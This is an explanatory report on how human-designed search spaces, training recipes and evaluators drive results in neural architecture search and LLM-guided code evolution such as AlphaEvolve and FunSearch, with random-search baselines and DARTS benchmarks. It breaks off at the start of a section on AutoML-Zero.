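# Human-specified search spaces and evaluators in neural architecture search and LLM-guided discovery

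## What are search spaces, search strategies and evaluators?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a neural network's layout, meaning which operations it applies to its input, in what order, and how they connect. The idea dates from the late 1980s but drew little notice until 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used 800 graphics processors to find networks that could compete with hand-designed ones on standard image and language benchmarks. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) reports more than a thousand new papers on the subject in two years.

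A second, more recent kind of automated search is called code evolution. A large language model writes or edits a program, other code runs and scores it, and the better programs go back to the model as material for the next attempt. Google DeepMind built two such systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and has used them to find new mathematical constructions and new algorithms.

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) divides the subject into three parts, which also fit code evolution. The search space is the set of candidates that a search can produce. The search strategy is the procedure that picks which candidate to try next. The third part is a way of judging candidates, which the survey calls performance estimation and people who search over programs call an evaluator, a verifier or a fitness function. This report uses "evaluator" for all of these, meaning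 the code that runs a candidate and returns its score.

White and colleagues define the goal of neural architecture search as follows. Given a search space, a dataset, a training pipeline and a budget of time or computation, find the architecture in the space that reaches the highest validation accuracy within the budget. People usually supply all four inputs.

### A network of three layers

Suppose someone wants a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. She decides that it will have three layers in sequence, and that each layer will perform one of four operations: convolution with a 3×3 filter, convolution with a 5×5 filter, max pooling or average pooling. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and records how well each patch matches it. Pooling shrinks the image by keeping the largest or the average value in each patch. Elsken and colleagues call such networks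 chain-structured because each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Three layers with four options each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate networks, which make up the search space.

The evaluator trains a candidate network on, say, 40,000 labelled photographs for a set number of passes, then tests it on 5,000 others not used in training. The candidate's score is its held-out accuracy, the share of those 5,000 that it classifies correctly. A careful experimenter reserves a third set of photographs for a final test of the best candidate, because the highest of 64 scores is partly due to luck.

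With only 64 candidates, she can train them all and needs no search strategy. A chain of twenty layers with the same four options already has more than a trillion members, and White and colleagues put common search spaces at anything from a few thousand architectures to over 10²⁰. Searching spaces this large requires a strategy for choosing which networks to train. An evolutionary strategy keeps a population of trained networks, picks a good one, changes one of its layers and trains the result. In the small example, each network has nine neighbours that differ from it in one layer. Reinforcement learning instead trains a controller, often itself a neural network, that chooses the options layer by layer and receives the accuracy as its reward. The strategy and evaluator can also overlap, as in one-shot methods, which train a single large network that contains every candidate as a part, so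 that the same process both explores and scores the candidates.

No search strategy can return a four-layer network from this space, or one whose third layer also takes the original photograph as input, because the person who defined the space excluded both before the search began. That person also fixed the number of filters in each layer and the training recipe. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge makes the space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding anything beyond current human knowledge. A larger space with more primitive building blocks leaves room for novelty but takes longer to search. Much of the field settled on a compromise in which the search designs only a small block of operations, called a cell, and a fixed layout repeats it.

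### Random sampling and random search

Measuring what a search strategy contributes requires a baseline. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two very simple ones. Random sampling draws one candidate at random and returns it without scoring it, so its expected score is the average over the space. Random search draws many candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the best.

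The best of k random draws from a large search space falls, on average, 1/(k + 1) of the way down from the top of the ranking. Each candidate has a position u between 0 and 1, the share of the space that it beats. If there are no ties, a uniform draw lands at or below u with probability u. The best of k independent draws lands at or below u only if all k of them do, which has probability uᵏ. The density of the best position is therefore kuᵏ⁻¹, and its mean is the integral of u · kuᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which equals k/(k + 1), or 1/(k + 1) below the top. The average distance from the top is a tenth of the space with nine draws and a hundredth with 99. White and colleagues give the rule as the top 100/k per cent, which is almost the same when k is large. In the example, training eight different networks out of the 64 and keeping the best yields, on average, about the seventh best of all.

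The result doesn't depend on the size of the space. On average, the best of 99 random draws from 10¹⁸ networks ranks at the same percentile as the best of 99 from a million.

How good the top hundredth is, though, depends on how the scores are spread. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), the best of 2,000 random draws from a benchmark of some 423,000 small image networks averaged 93.66% accuracy, against 94.18% for the best network in the space. In a space where only one candidate in a million works at all, the top hundredth consists almost entirely of failures. It therefore helps to also calculate the chance that k draws include at least one candidate that is good enough. If a share p of the space is good enough, each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018)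 uses this formula for the case where 5% of the settings are good, in which 50 draws succeed more than nine times in ten.

| Random draws | Average distance of the best draw from the top | Chance of a good candidate if 5% are good | Chance if 0.1% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 92% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 63% |

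Even a large search space can have a high share of good candidates. A chain of ten layers with four options each has 1,048,576 possible networks. If only the first layer matters, and one of its four options is right, then a quarter of the space is good and 11 random draws find a good network with 95% probability. If five layers have to be right, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 draws. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that something like this may explain why random search does well in architecture search, because researchers had tuned the search spaces over years of experiments on a few familiar datasets.

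A good result is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory runs a new search strategy in a space where a quarter of the candidates are excellent, and it finds an excellent network. Eight random draws would have had a 90% chance of finding one too. Lindauer and Hutter therefore ask researchers to run both baselines with the same evaluation criterion as the new method and to give random search the same amount of time. If random sampling scores highly, the space and the training recipe probably explain the score. Only a method's improvement over random search is evidence for its strategy.

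*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports such a comparison between random search and an evolutionary strategy on six tasks, with the same search space, starting network and training recipe throughout. Each won on three tasks, which, according to the paper, suggests that the space has a high density of strong candidates. Six tasks are too few to rank the two, but a much better strategy would probably have won more than half of them. However, White and colleagues also cite work in which random search did poorly in large, diverse spaces.

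### Language models and programs

Evolutionary search makes new candidates out of old ones. Traditionally it does this with hand-written rules, such as changing one layer (mutation) or joining half of one candidate to half of another (crossover). These rules work well enough for chains of layers but badly for program code, because a random change to a line of code tends to break it. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) also notes that effective rules get harder to design as programs become more complicated. A language model can replace these rules. The search software prompts it with one or more earlier programs, often with their scores, and asks for an improved version. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of human code, it can return the kind of edit a programmer might try. The evaluator scores the new program, and the software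 decides whether to keep it for later prompts.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this with an image classifier similar to the three-layer one. The current program has three residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut around them. The model's edit replaces them with six and swaps the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training) for one that penalises large weights. A search over the 64 networks could have made neither change, because its space fixed the depth and the training recipe. The function that scores the classifier is outside the parts of the file that the model can edit.

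A search over programs can also find things that are not programs, by looking for code that generates them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) built FunSearch to work this way in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, whereas most computer searches look for the solution directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* with a problem about graphs. The goal is to join pairs of 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a closed loop of three or four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, and so 2¹²²⁵ possible graphs. A search over objects starts from one graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score improves. A search over programs changes Python code that outputs a graph, and scores the code by the graph it produces.

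Each attempt then takes far more computation, because it calls a language model instead of just adding a line to a graph, and the search may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which they present without measurements, for why searching over programs can still be worthwhile. Many optimal objects, including the best graph for this problem, can be described in a short piece of code, and many different programs can produce the same object. The countless untidy graphs on which an object search gets stuck may not correspond to any simple program. Where scoring is fast, they also evolve programs that themselves search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds, so one slow call to the model leads to millions of fast trials. Novikov and colleagues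 find that whether to evolve the object, code that builds it or a program that searches for it depends on the problem. They suspect that code that builds the object directly works better when the answer is highly symmetric, and that a custom search program works better when it is not.

The calculation about random draws also applies to language models, except that a model draws from the programs that its training and prompt make likely, not uniformly from all possible programs. A simple baseline is to send the model the same prompt k times and keep the best program. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) calls this "IID random sampling", though in Lindauer and Hutter's terms it is random search. Ties aside, on average a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the model's possible answers to that prompt, weighted by their probability, would be better than the one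 kept. A good hint in the prompt can therefore improve the results as a well-chosen space does in architecture search, and can likewise make the search strategy look better than it is.

People still shape the search when a model can edit any code, even though a general programming language can express any network or algorithm that a computer can run, which appears to remove the hand-made search space. In Novikov and colleagues' overview of AlphaEvolve, a human defines the "What?" by setting the evaluation criteria and providing a first solution and, optionally, background knowledge, while the system works out the "How?". Gideoni and colleagues observe that method developers or domain experts typically design the search space, domain knowledge and evaluation by hand, and expect further improvements to come more from these than from the search itself. If human specifications accounted for most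 of the quality in architecture search, does a model that can edit any code change that?

Whether people have to supply the search space and evaluator matters for forecasts that AI will automate AI research, because research includes deciding what to search for and how to score it, and because AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of the language model it runs on. As long as people have to supply them, how fast they can do this limits how far faster searches can speed up research as a whole. That limit would loosen only if models could supply them too.

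## Where did the gains of neural architecture search come from?

The evidence that people contributed more than search algorithms to the quality of searched networks comes from a few experiments, most published in 2019. Nearly all used cell-based search spaces, of which NASNet and DARTS matter most.

### What the search could choose

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues built the NASNet space in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) so that they could search on a small dataset, CIFAR-10, and reuse the result on a large one. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. They fixed the macro-architecture, the layout of the cells, by hand. It uses normal cells, which keep the image at the same size, and reduction cells, which halve its height and width. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) describes a layout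 with three stacks of N normal cells. All normal cells share one design, but each learns its own weights. People choose N and the number of filters in the first layer, and the number of filters doubles whenever the image shrinks.

A NASNet cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the search picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 available operations, mostly convolutions and pooling of various sizes, because they were common in published networks. The idea of repeating a cell also came from hand-designed networks, such as Inception and ResNet. Zoph and colleagues called the search space their main contribution. Their search ran on 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days and led to a network with a 2.40% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with the previous record of 2.56%. Random search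 in the same space did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which they took as a sign that the space was well constructed.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, brought the cost of a search down from 2,000 GPU-days to about four. DARTS stands for differentiable architecture search, and the name covers both a search method and the space that goes with it. The method avoids training candidates one at a time. Each connection in the cell carries a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations at once:

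ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

Here x is the input to the connection, o runs over the operations, and the number αₒ sets how much operation o contributes. Gradient descent alternates between changing the α values to lower the error on validation images and changing the network's ordinary weights to lower the error on training images. When the search ends, each node keeps its two strongest connections and the strongest operation on each.

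The DARTS cell has seven nodes. Two input nodes hold the outputs of the two preceding cells, four are intermediate nodes, and the last concatenates the intermediate results. Each intermediate node applies one operation to each of two different earlier nodes and adds the results. There are seven operations: separable convolutions with 3×3 and 5×5 filters, dilated versions of both, 3×3 max pooling, 3×3 average pooling, and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. Separable convolutions split the work into two steps that take less computation, and dilated ones spread the filter over a wider patch. An eighth option, "zero", removes a connection during the search but cannot appear in the final cell. For the final network, Liu and colleagues stack 20 cells, with reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way through, and train it for 600 epochs, or passes over the data. *On Redundancy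 and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2022) calls this search space the most influential in cell-based search.

### A billion cells and 214 random networks

The size of the DARTS space follows from these rules. Each intermediate node takes two inputs from earlier nodes. The first node has one possible pair of inputs, the second has three, the third six and the fourth ten, so there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to wire the cell. Each of the eight connections carries one of seven operations, which gives 7⁸ = 5,764,801 combinations. There are therefore 180 × 7⁸ = 1,037,664,180 possible cells, or about 10⁹. Because the search chooses the normal and reduction cells separately, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs of cells.

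Even networks picked at random from this large space reached high accuracy. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, sampled 214 of them and trained each in full on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%.

If the accuracies follow a normal curve, a random search of eight architectures would reach a best accuracy of about 97.36% on average (1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or 97.03 + 1.42 × 0.23). This estimate is probably a little high, because the upper tail is shorter than that of a normal curve, which would put the best of 214 at almost 97.7%.

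Part of the winner's lead would also be luck. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice, with different random seeds (which set the starting weights, among other things), and accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Variation of that size would account for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 networks, so the winner of eight would score nearer 97.3% if retrained. Liu and colleagues' published cell averages 97.24% over ten training runs.

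Eight random draws would therefore do about as well as DARTS but would use more compute. Liu and colleagues give a figure of 1.5 GPU-days per full training, so eight trainings would take 12 GPU-days. DARTS needs about 6.5, including the final training of its chosen cell.

### Eight search methods against random sampling

Comparing published accuracies says little about search strategies, because each new method tends to arrive with its own space and training recipe. Yang and colleagues took eight methods with available code and ran each on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph in 100 classes), Sport8 (sporting events), MIT67 (indoor scenes) and Flowers102 (flower species). For each method and dataset they ran the search eight times with different seeds. They also drew eight random architectures from the method's own space, and trained both groups with the method's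 own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (Accₘ − Accᵣ) / Accᵣ

where Accₘ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and Accᵣ that of the random ones. The baseline is random sampling, not the harder one of random search.

| Relative improvement, % | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
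| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

In 13 of the 40 cases the searched networks did worse than the random ones, and the average improvement over all 40 was 0.14%. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS that removes weak operations in stages, beat the random networks on all five datasets. Seven of the eight methods were at least slightly better than random on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues suggest that the methods did less well on the other datasets because most of the inventors had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10. If so, some of the small gain in the first row came from human tuning.

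### Training recipes and a worse set of operations

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of the different methods differed more from one another than any method did from its own baseline. They suspected that differences in training recipes were the cause, so they drew eight random networks from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 under ten recipes. The plainest recipe trained for 600 epochs. The fullest trained for 1,500 epochs, raised the initial number of filters from 36 to 50, and added several common techniques. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, AutoAugment applies learned distortions to the images, DropPath randomly switches off connections, and auxiliary towers add a second output partway through the network to help training.

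The fullest training recipe beat the plainest by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, showed a similar pattern under the same recipes. Part of the 3-point gain came from using a larger network, with 50 initial filters, rather than from training, but people still made that change outside the search.

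In a smaller example from the NASNet results of Zoph and colleagues, the same network had an error rate of 3.41% without cutout and 2.65% with it. This difference of 0.76 points is larger than any search gain that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the DARTS space worse by replacing its operations with plain convolutions (1×1, 3×3, 7×7 and 11×11), two sizes of max pooling, a skip connection and "none". They then trained 56 random networks from the new space with the standard DARTS recipe. The distribution of accuracies moved down by only 0.18 points. They suggest that the cell's structure and the layout around it mostly determine accuracy. In support, they found that the number of cells, which a person picks, had a much larger effect on accuracy than the differences between random networks.

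### Random search on an equal budget

Earlier papers had reported far larger advantages for search. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, a method in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes cells, and examined whether its results came from the search or the search space. One random pair of cells was trained and had an error rate of 6.77% on CIFAR-10, against 3.54% for ENAS, and the paper concluded that training the controller was crucial. But a single random pair is a very weak baseline. The worst of Yang and colleagues' 214 random networks had an error rate of 3.82%, although they used a somewhat different search space and a stronger training recipe.

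In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. They used the DARTS search space and two standard tasks, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. In the Penn Treebank task, a recurrent network predicts the next word in English text. Its score is perplexity, roughly the number of words its prediction is split between, so lower is better.

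They tried two versions, which differ only in the evaluator. One stops weak candidates early. It trains every candidate for one epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10 it evaluated more than 700 networks in nine GPU-days. The other uses weight sharing, in which all candidates use a single set of weights. ENAS introduced this technique, and DARTS also relies on it. For each small batch of training images, the program picks a random architecture and updates only the weights that architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the finished weights, without training any of them separately, and keeps the best.

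| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as Liu and colleagues ran it | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

With a better evaluator, random search closed most of the gap to DARTS on images and slightly outperformed DARTS on text. Liu and colleagues' random baseline had been weak for at least two reasons. It tried only 24 cells for images and eight for text, and it picked the winner for images after 100 epochs of training. Li and Talwalkar found that this is too soon. Of four cells they compared, the one ranked first after 100 epochs was last after 600.

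Repeat runs make the result a little less favourable to random search. Six runs of random search with weight sharing on CIFAR-10 gave error rates between 2.85% and 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, so DARTS probably kept a small lead there. A second run on Penn Treebank gave 56.5 instead of 55.5, a bigger difference than that between random search and DARTS. The weight-sharing version also needed tuning. The final cells of four trials averaged 3.45% error with DARTS's default settings, and 3.03% after Li and Talwalkar adjusted the training length, the network size and a few other settings. On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed network with a more elaborate output layer reached 54.4, better than all the searched cells.

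*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) similarly described random search as an extremely strong baseline, and added that the searches ran in spaces already known to contain good networks.

### What went wrong with the scoring

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with random sampling. They ran each method ten times with different seeds, drew ten random architectures from the same space, and trained all of the resulting networks with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.62% for DARTS, 96.76% for ENAS, 96.86% for NAO and 95.99% for BayesNAS. On Penn Treebank, the random networks had an average validation perplexity of 60.13. ENAS did better, at 59.88, while DARTS (60.61) and NAO (61.99) did worse.

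They conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. This is right for Penn Treebank, but their own significance tests suggest otherwise for CIFAR-10. There the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the method were no better than random) is 0.01 for ENAS and 0.00 to two decimal places for NAO, so those two methods seem to have made a real improvement of 0.3 or 0.4 points. The random networks also averaged half a point less than the 214 of Yang and colleagues, which should come from the same space. That difference is larger than the gain from any of the searches here, so differences in how two laboratories train a network can evidently matter more than the choice of search method.

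Yu and colleagues then asked whether the searches gained so little because the space contained nothing much better or because they missed better networks that were there. To find out, they used spaces small enough to evaluate every network. In one, with just 32 recurrent cells, they trained each cell ten times. None of the three methods they tested, DARTS, ENAS and NAO, ever found the best cell, and DARTS never found one of the top five.

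The larger test used NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for 423,624 small image networks that other researchers had trained in full. The best cell from ten runs ranked 19,552nd for NAO, 57,079th for DARTS and 96,939th for ENAS. Yu and colleagues give the probability that each method beats a random policy on the same budget as 0.62, 0.24 and 0.07, respectively. These figures match the probability that a network ranked r among N beats all of ten random draws, which is about (1 − r/N)¹⁰. For NAO, that is (1 − 19,552/423,624)¹⁰ = 0.62.

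Weight sharing was the main cause. Yu and colleagues ranked a sample of NAS-Bench-101 networks by their scores with shared weights and compared this with the ranking after separate training. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.195. For the 32 recurrent cells it was −0.004. When they gave NAO and ENAS the recorded accuracies instead, the best cells ranked 3,543rd and 4,610th, and the chance of beating the ten random draws rose to 0.92 and 0.90. The search strategies were the same as before, but they had been using scores that put the candidates in nearly random order.

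*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) found that the internal state of ENAS's controller contained little meaningful information about the architectures it proposed. The paper gives this as the reason random search did about as well.

### Why a narrow range of accuracies hides a good search

In the DARTS space, the best of 214 random networks beat the average by 0.53 points. Even a perfect strategy probably could not have gained much more, and a useless one would have done no worse than average. So a small improvement over random sampling does not show that a strategy is poor, because the strategy may have found nearly all the improvement available.

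Random variation also makes small differences hard to measure. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the average of eight networks has a standard error of about 0.08, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.12. If searched networks vary as much as random ones, comparing eight against eight can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a point or more, which is about half of the 0.53 points available. Many of the CIFAR-10 differences that Yang and colleagues report are close to this limit. Rankings of individual networks are also unstable. When Yang and colleagues retrained the same 32 networks with a second seed, the rank correlation between the two runs was only 0.48. Changing the number of cells moved some networks by up to 18 places out of 32. This affects methods such as DARTS, which search with eight cells and build the final network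 with 20.

Later methods that searched the same space as DARTS improved on it only slightly. *L2NAS* (2021) lists average accuracies of 97.24% for DARTS, 97.43% for its successor PC-DARTS, 97.50% for a later refinement called GAEA, and 97.51% for its own method, a rise of 0.27 percentage points in three years. The newer results are about two standard deviations above the mean for randomly sampled networks, so these methods find unusually good networks, but this gain is small compared with the effect of the training recipe.

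Accuracy points can understate improvements near 100%, where half a point is a substantial share of the remaining errors. The average random network misclassifies 2.97% of the images and the best of the 214 misclassifies 2.44%, nearly a fifth fewer. The relative-improvement formula makes such gains look small because it divides by accuracy instead of error. Measured by the share of errors removed, however, the fullest training recipe achieved a larger gain, eliminating more than half of them.

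### Spaces where search beats random search

Accuracy varies much more in NAS-Bench-101. Yu and colleagues report a mean of 90.93% with a standard deviation of 5.84 points, and some of the networks barely train. The benchmark's cells have up to five interior nodes, and each node uses one of only three operations. Because every network's recorded result comes from the same training recipe, comparing search strategies on it excludes the effect of the recipe.

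In this space, the best of 2,000 random draws averages the 93.66% mentioned earlier. The 94.18% beside it is the average test accuracy of an ideal search that knows every validation score. The best network on the test images scores 94.32%, but no search that relies on validation scores can reliably identify it. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* reports that an evolutionary strategy reached 93.97% after training 2,000 networks, which is more than half of the difference between random and ideal search. The paper's own method trains 172 random networks, fits a model that predicts accuracy from a network's layout, predicts the accuracy of the others, and trains the most promising. After training about 1,000 networks in total, it performed about as well as the ideal search. It was roughly 23 times faster than evolution at reaching the test accuracy that evolution had after 5,000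 networks.

*Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) used decision trees to predict accuracy and found the best network in the space after training 22 times fewer networks than random search. This test is hard on random search, which must go through half of the space on average to find one particular network. Still, search strategies clearly beat random search when scores are accurate and there is enough spread between candidates. The gain in final accuracy remains about half a point, but it is measured against the best of 2,000 draws, a much stronger baseline than the average network in Yang and colleagues' table.

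A second kind of counter-evidence comes from searches that include running speed in the score. MnasNet and EfficientNet, two well-known families of image networks from Google, came from searches that weighed accuracy against the amount of computation required. For EfficientNet, people then enlarged the network the search found, using a fixed rule for depth, width and image size. Experiments that measure only accuracy can miss what such a search achieves, since two networks with the same accuracy may differ greatly in speed. But the quality of a network found this way could still come from the search space, so these searches also need to be compared with random search.

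*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* compares its method with a random baseline on ImageNet, in a space of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ networks where each layer has its own choice of operation. The goal was a network that takes about 84 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 1 phone. The baseline involved training 256 random networks that ran in 75 to 85 milliseconds, then training those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy for longer. The network chosen with the predictor was clearly more accurate than the baseline's best. It was about as accurate as the one found by ProxylessNAS, a more complicated method for which other researchers had designed the space. People had still chosen the blocks, the resolution of each block and the number of filters, but the search improved accuracy within those limits.

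### Three claims that need different evidence

Summaries of these studies often merge three separate claims into a single statement, such as that architecture search "doesn't work" or that "the space is everything". The evidence is stronger for some of the three than for others.

In DARTS-like spaces, the search methods of 2018 and 2019 barely beat random sampling from the same space, with gains of a few tenths of a point at most. Yang and colleagues tested this directly in a benchmark, as did Yu and colleagues in a ten-seed comparison. Li and Talwalkar tested something slightly different, since their random searches evaluated hundreds or thousands of candidates. They showed that a sophisticated strategy adds little to random choice when the evaluator is good, but they did not test whether searching at all beats taking one network at random. The finding does not extend to NAS-Bench-101, where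 the strategies that had failed with shared weights did well with accurate scores.

Among candidate architectures in a single good search space, the training protocol matters more than which architecture is chosen. The main evidence is the gap of more than 3 points between training recipes, and the effect of cutout on NASNet supports it. These experiments don't show that architecture in general is unimportant, because none of them compared a modern recipe on a bad architecture with a plain recipe on a good one.

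The claim that most of the networks' quality comes from the designed space matters most for language models that write code, but it has the least direct support. The high average of random DARTS networks and the small loss from the clumsy operations both fit the claim well. The small loss also suggests that the quality lies in the wiring rules and the macro-architecture. However, the separate contributions of the space and the training recipe can't be determined from a high average within one space. Random networks in NAS-Bench-101 average six points less than those in the DARTS space, but the two groups also differ in size and training. A direct test would keep the recipe fixed, remove some of the human restrictions on the space, and measure how much worse the random networks perform and how much of the loss a search can recover.

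## What happened when architecture search was given wider spaces?

A search in the DARTS space can only return stacks of repeated convolutional cells, so even the best strategy could not have found the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricted spaces are probably why people came up with self-attention, the Transformer's central operation, before architecture search did. A wider space can hold better candidates, but good ones usually make up a smaller share of it, and testing each candidate still takes as much compute.

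### How fast good candidates become rare

Suppose each candidate is a short program in which every line has ten options and only one is right. Then one in 100 two-line programs is good, compared with one in a billion nine-line programs. If a share p of the space is good, random search needs 1/p trials on average to find its first good program, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of finding one. The average is therefore 100 trials for two-line programs and one billion for nine-line programs, while a 95% chance takes about 300 and three billion trials, respectively.

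Whether such a search is practical depends on how quickly the evaluator can test each candidate. Liu and colleagues estimate that fully training one DARTS network takes about 1.5 GPU-days. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested up to 10,000 tiny candidates per second on a single processor core.

| Share of good candidates | Average trials to the first hit | Time at 1.5 GPU-days each | Time at 10,000 per second |
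|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 150 GPU-days | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 41,000 GPU-years | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 4.1 million GPU-years | 28 hours |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 4.1 billion GPU-years | 3.2 years |

A strategy that builds on earlier candidates can do much better if partly correct programs get partial credit. Suppose the score rises with every correct line, and the search changes one random line at a time to a random option, keeping only improvements. When w lines are wrong, a change helps with probability w/90. Fixing nine wrong lines therefore takes 90 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 255 trials on average, instead of a billion.

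Without partial credit, the search can't improve programs step by step. If programs score nothing until seven of the nine lines are right, only about one random program in 330,000 gets any score. Starting from a human-written program then helps a great deal.

### Randomly wired networks and RegNet

Some ways of widening a search space do not make good candidates rare. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) used three classical random-graph generators to decide how the parts of a network connect. One joins every pair of nodes with the same probability, another starts from a regular ring and redirects some of its connections, and the third adds nodes one by one, linking each mostly to nodes that already have many connections. Several variants of these generators produced networks with competitive accuracy on ImageNet, a large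 collection of labelled photographs.

A later study, *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025), which prunes such networks and uses them to classify chest X-rays, describes what people had fixed. The network has three random blocks of 32 nodes each, between hand-designed input and output layers. Connections always run from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one, which rules out loops. Each block has 496 pairs of nodes, so there are 2⁴⁹⁶, or about 10¹⁴⁹, possible wirings, compared with 180 for a DARTS cell. Good networks were evidently common among those the generators produced, although nothing had optimised their connections. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on designing better generators, which would still leave people to specify the space.

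Radosavovic and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), starting with a broad space of image networks and narrowing it by hand. To see whether each restriction helped, they measured how it changed the quality of randomly sampled networks. This comes close to the test missing from the DARTS studies.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how Radosavovic and colleagues restricted a search space of networks made of several stages, each a run of similar blocks. They first made all stages share one bottleneck ratio (how far a block narrows its data internally), then one group width (how many channels a convolution handles together). Both restrictions made the space smaller without changing the distribution of errors. Requiring later stages to be wider lowered the errors, as did requiring them to be deeper. In the best networks,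 width grew roughly linearly, with block j having about c₀ + cₐ·j channels.

The resulting family is called RegNet. One member had an error rate of 33.6%, compared with 35.0% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which is similar in size by one measure. Compared with ResNeXt, a stronger hand-designed family, RegNet had a lower error rate for a small network (33.2% against 33.5%) but a higher one for a larger network (32.5% against 32.1%). The textbook now teaches the rules and reports that they also hold for larger networks. An algorithm drew the samples, but people proposed the restrictions and decided which to keep.

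### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues searched for complete learning algorithms, using building blocks that contained almost no machine-learning knowledge. Each candidate is a program with three functions: Setup sets the starting values, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn adjusts the stored numbers after each training example. The programs read and write a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices. They use 65 operations that students typically learn by high school, such as addition, sines and matrix products. The operations don't include derivatives, so a program that trains a neural network has to construct its own gradient calculation.

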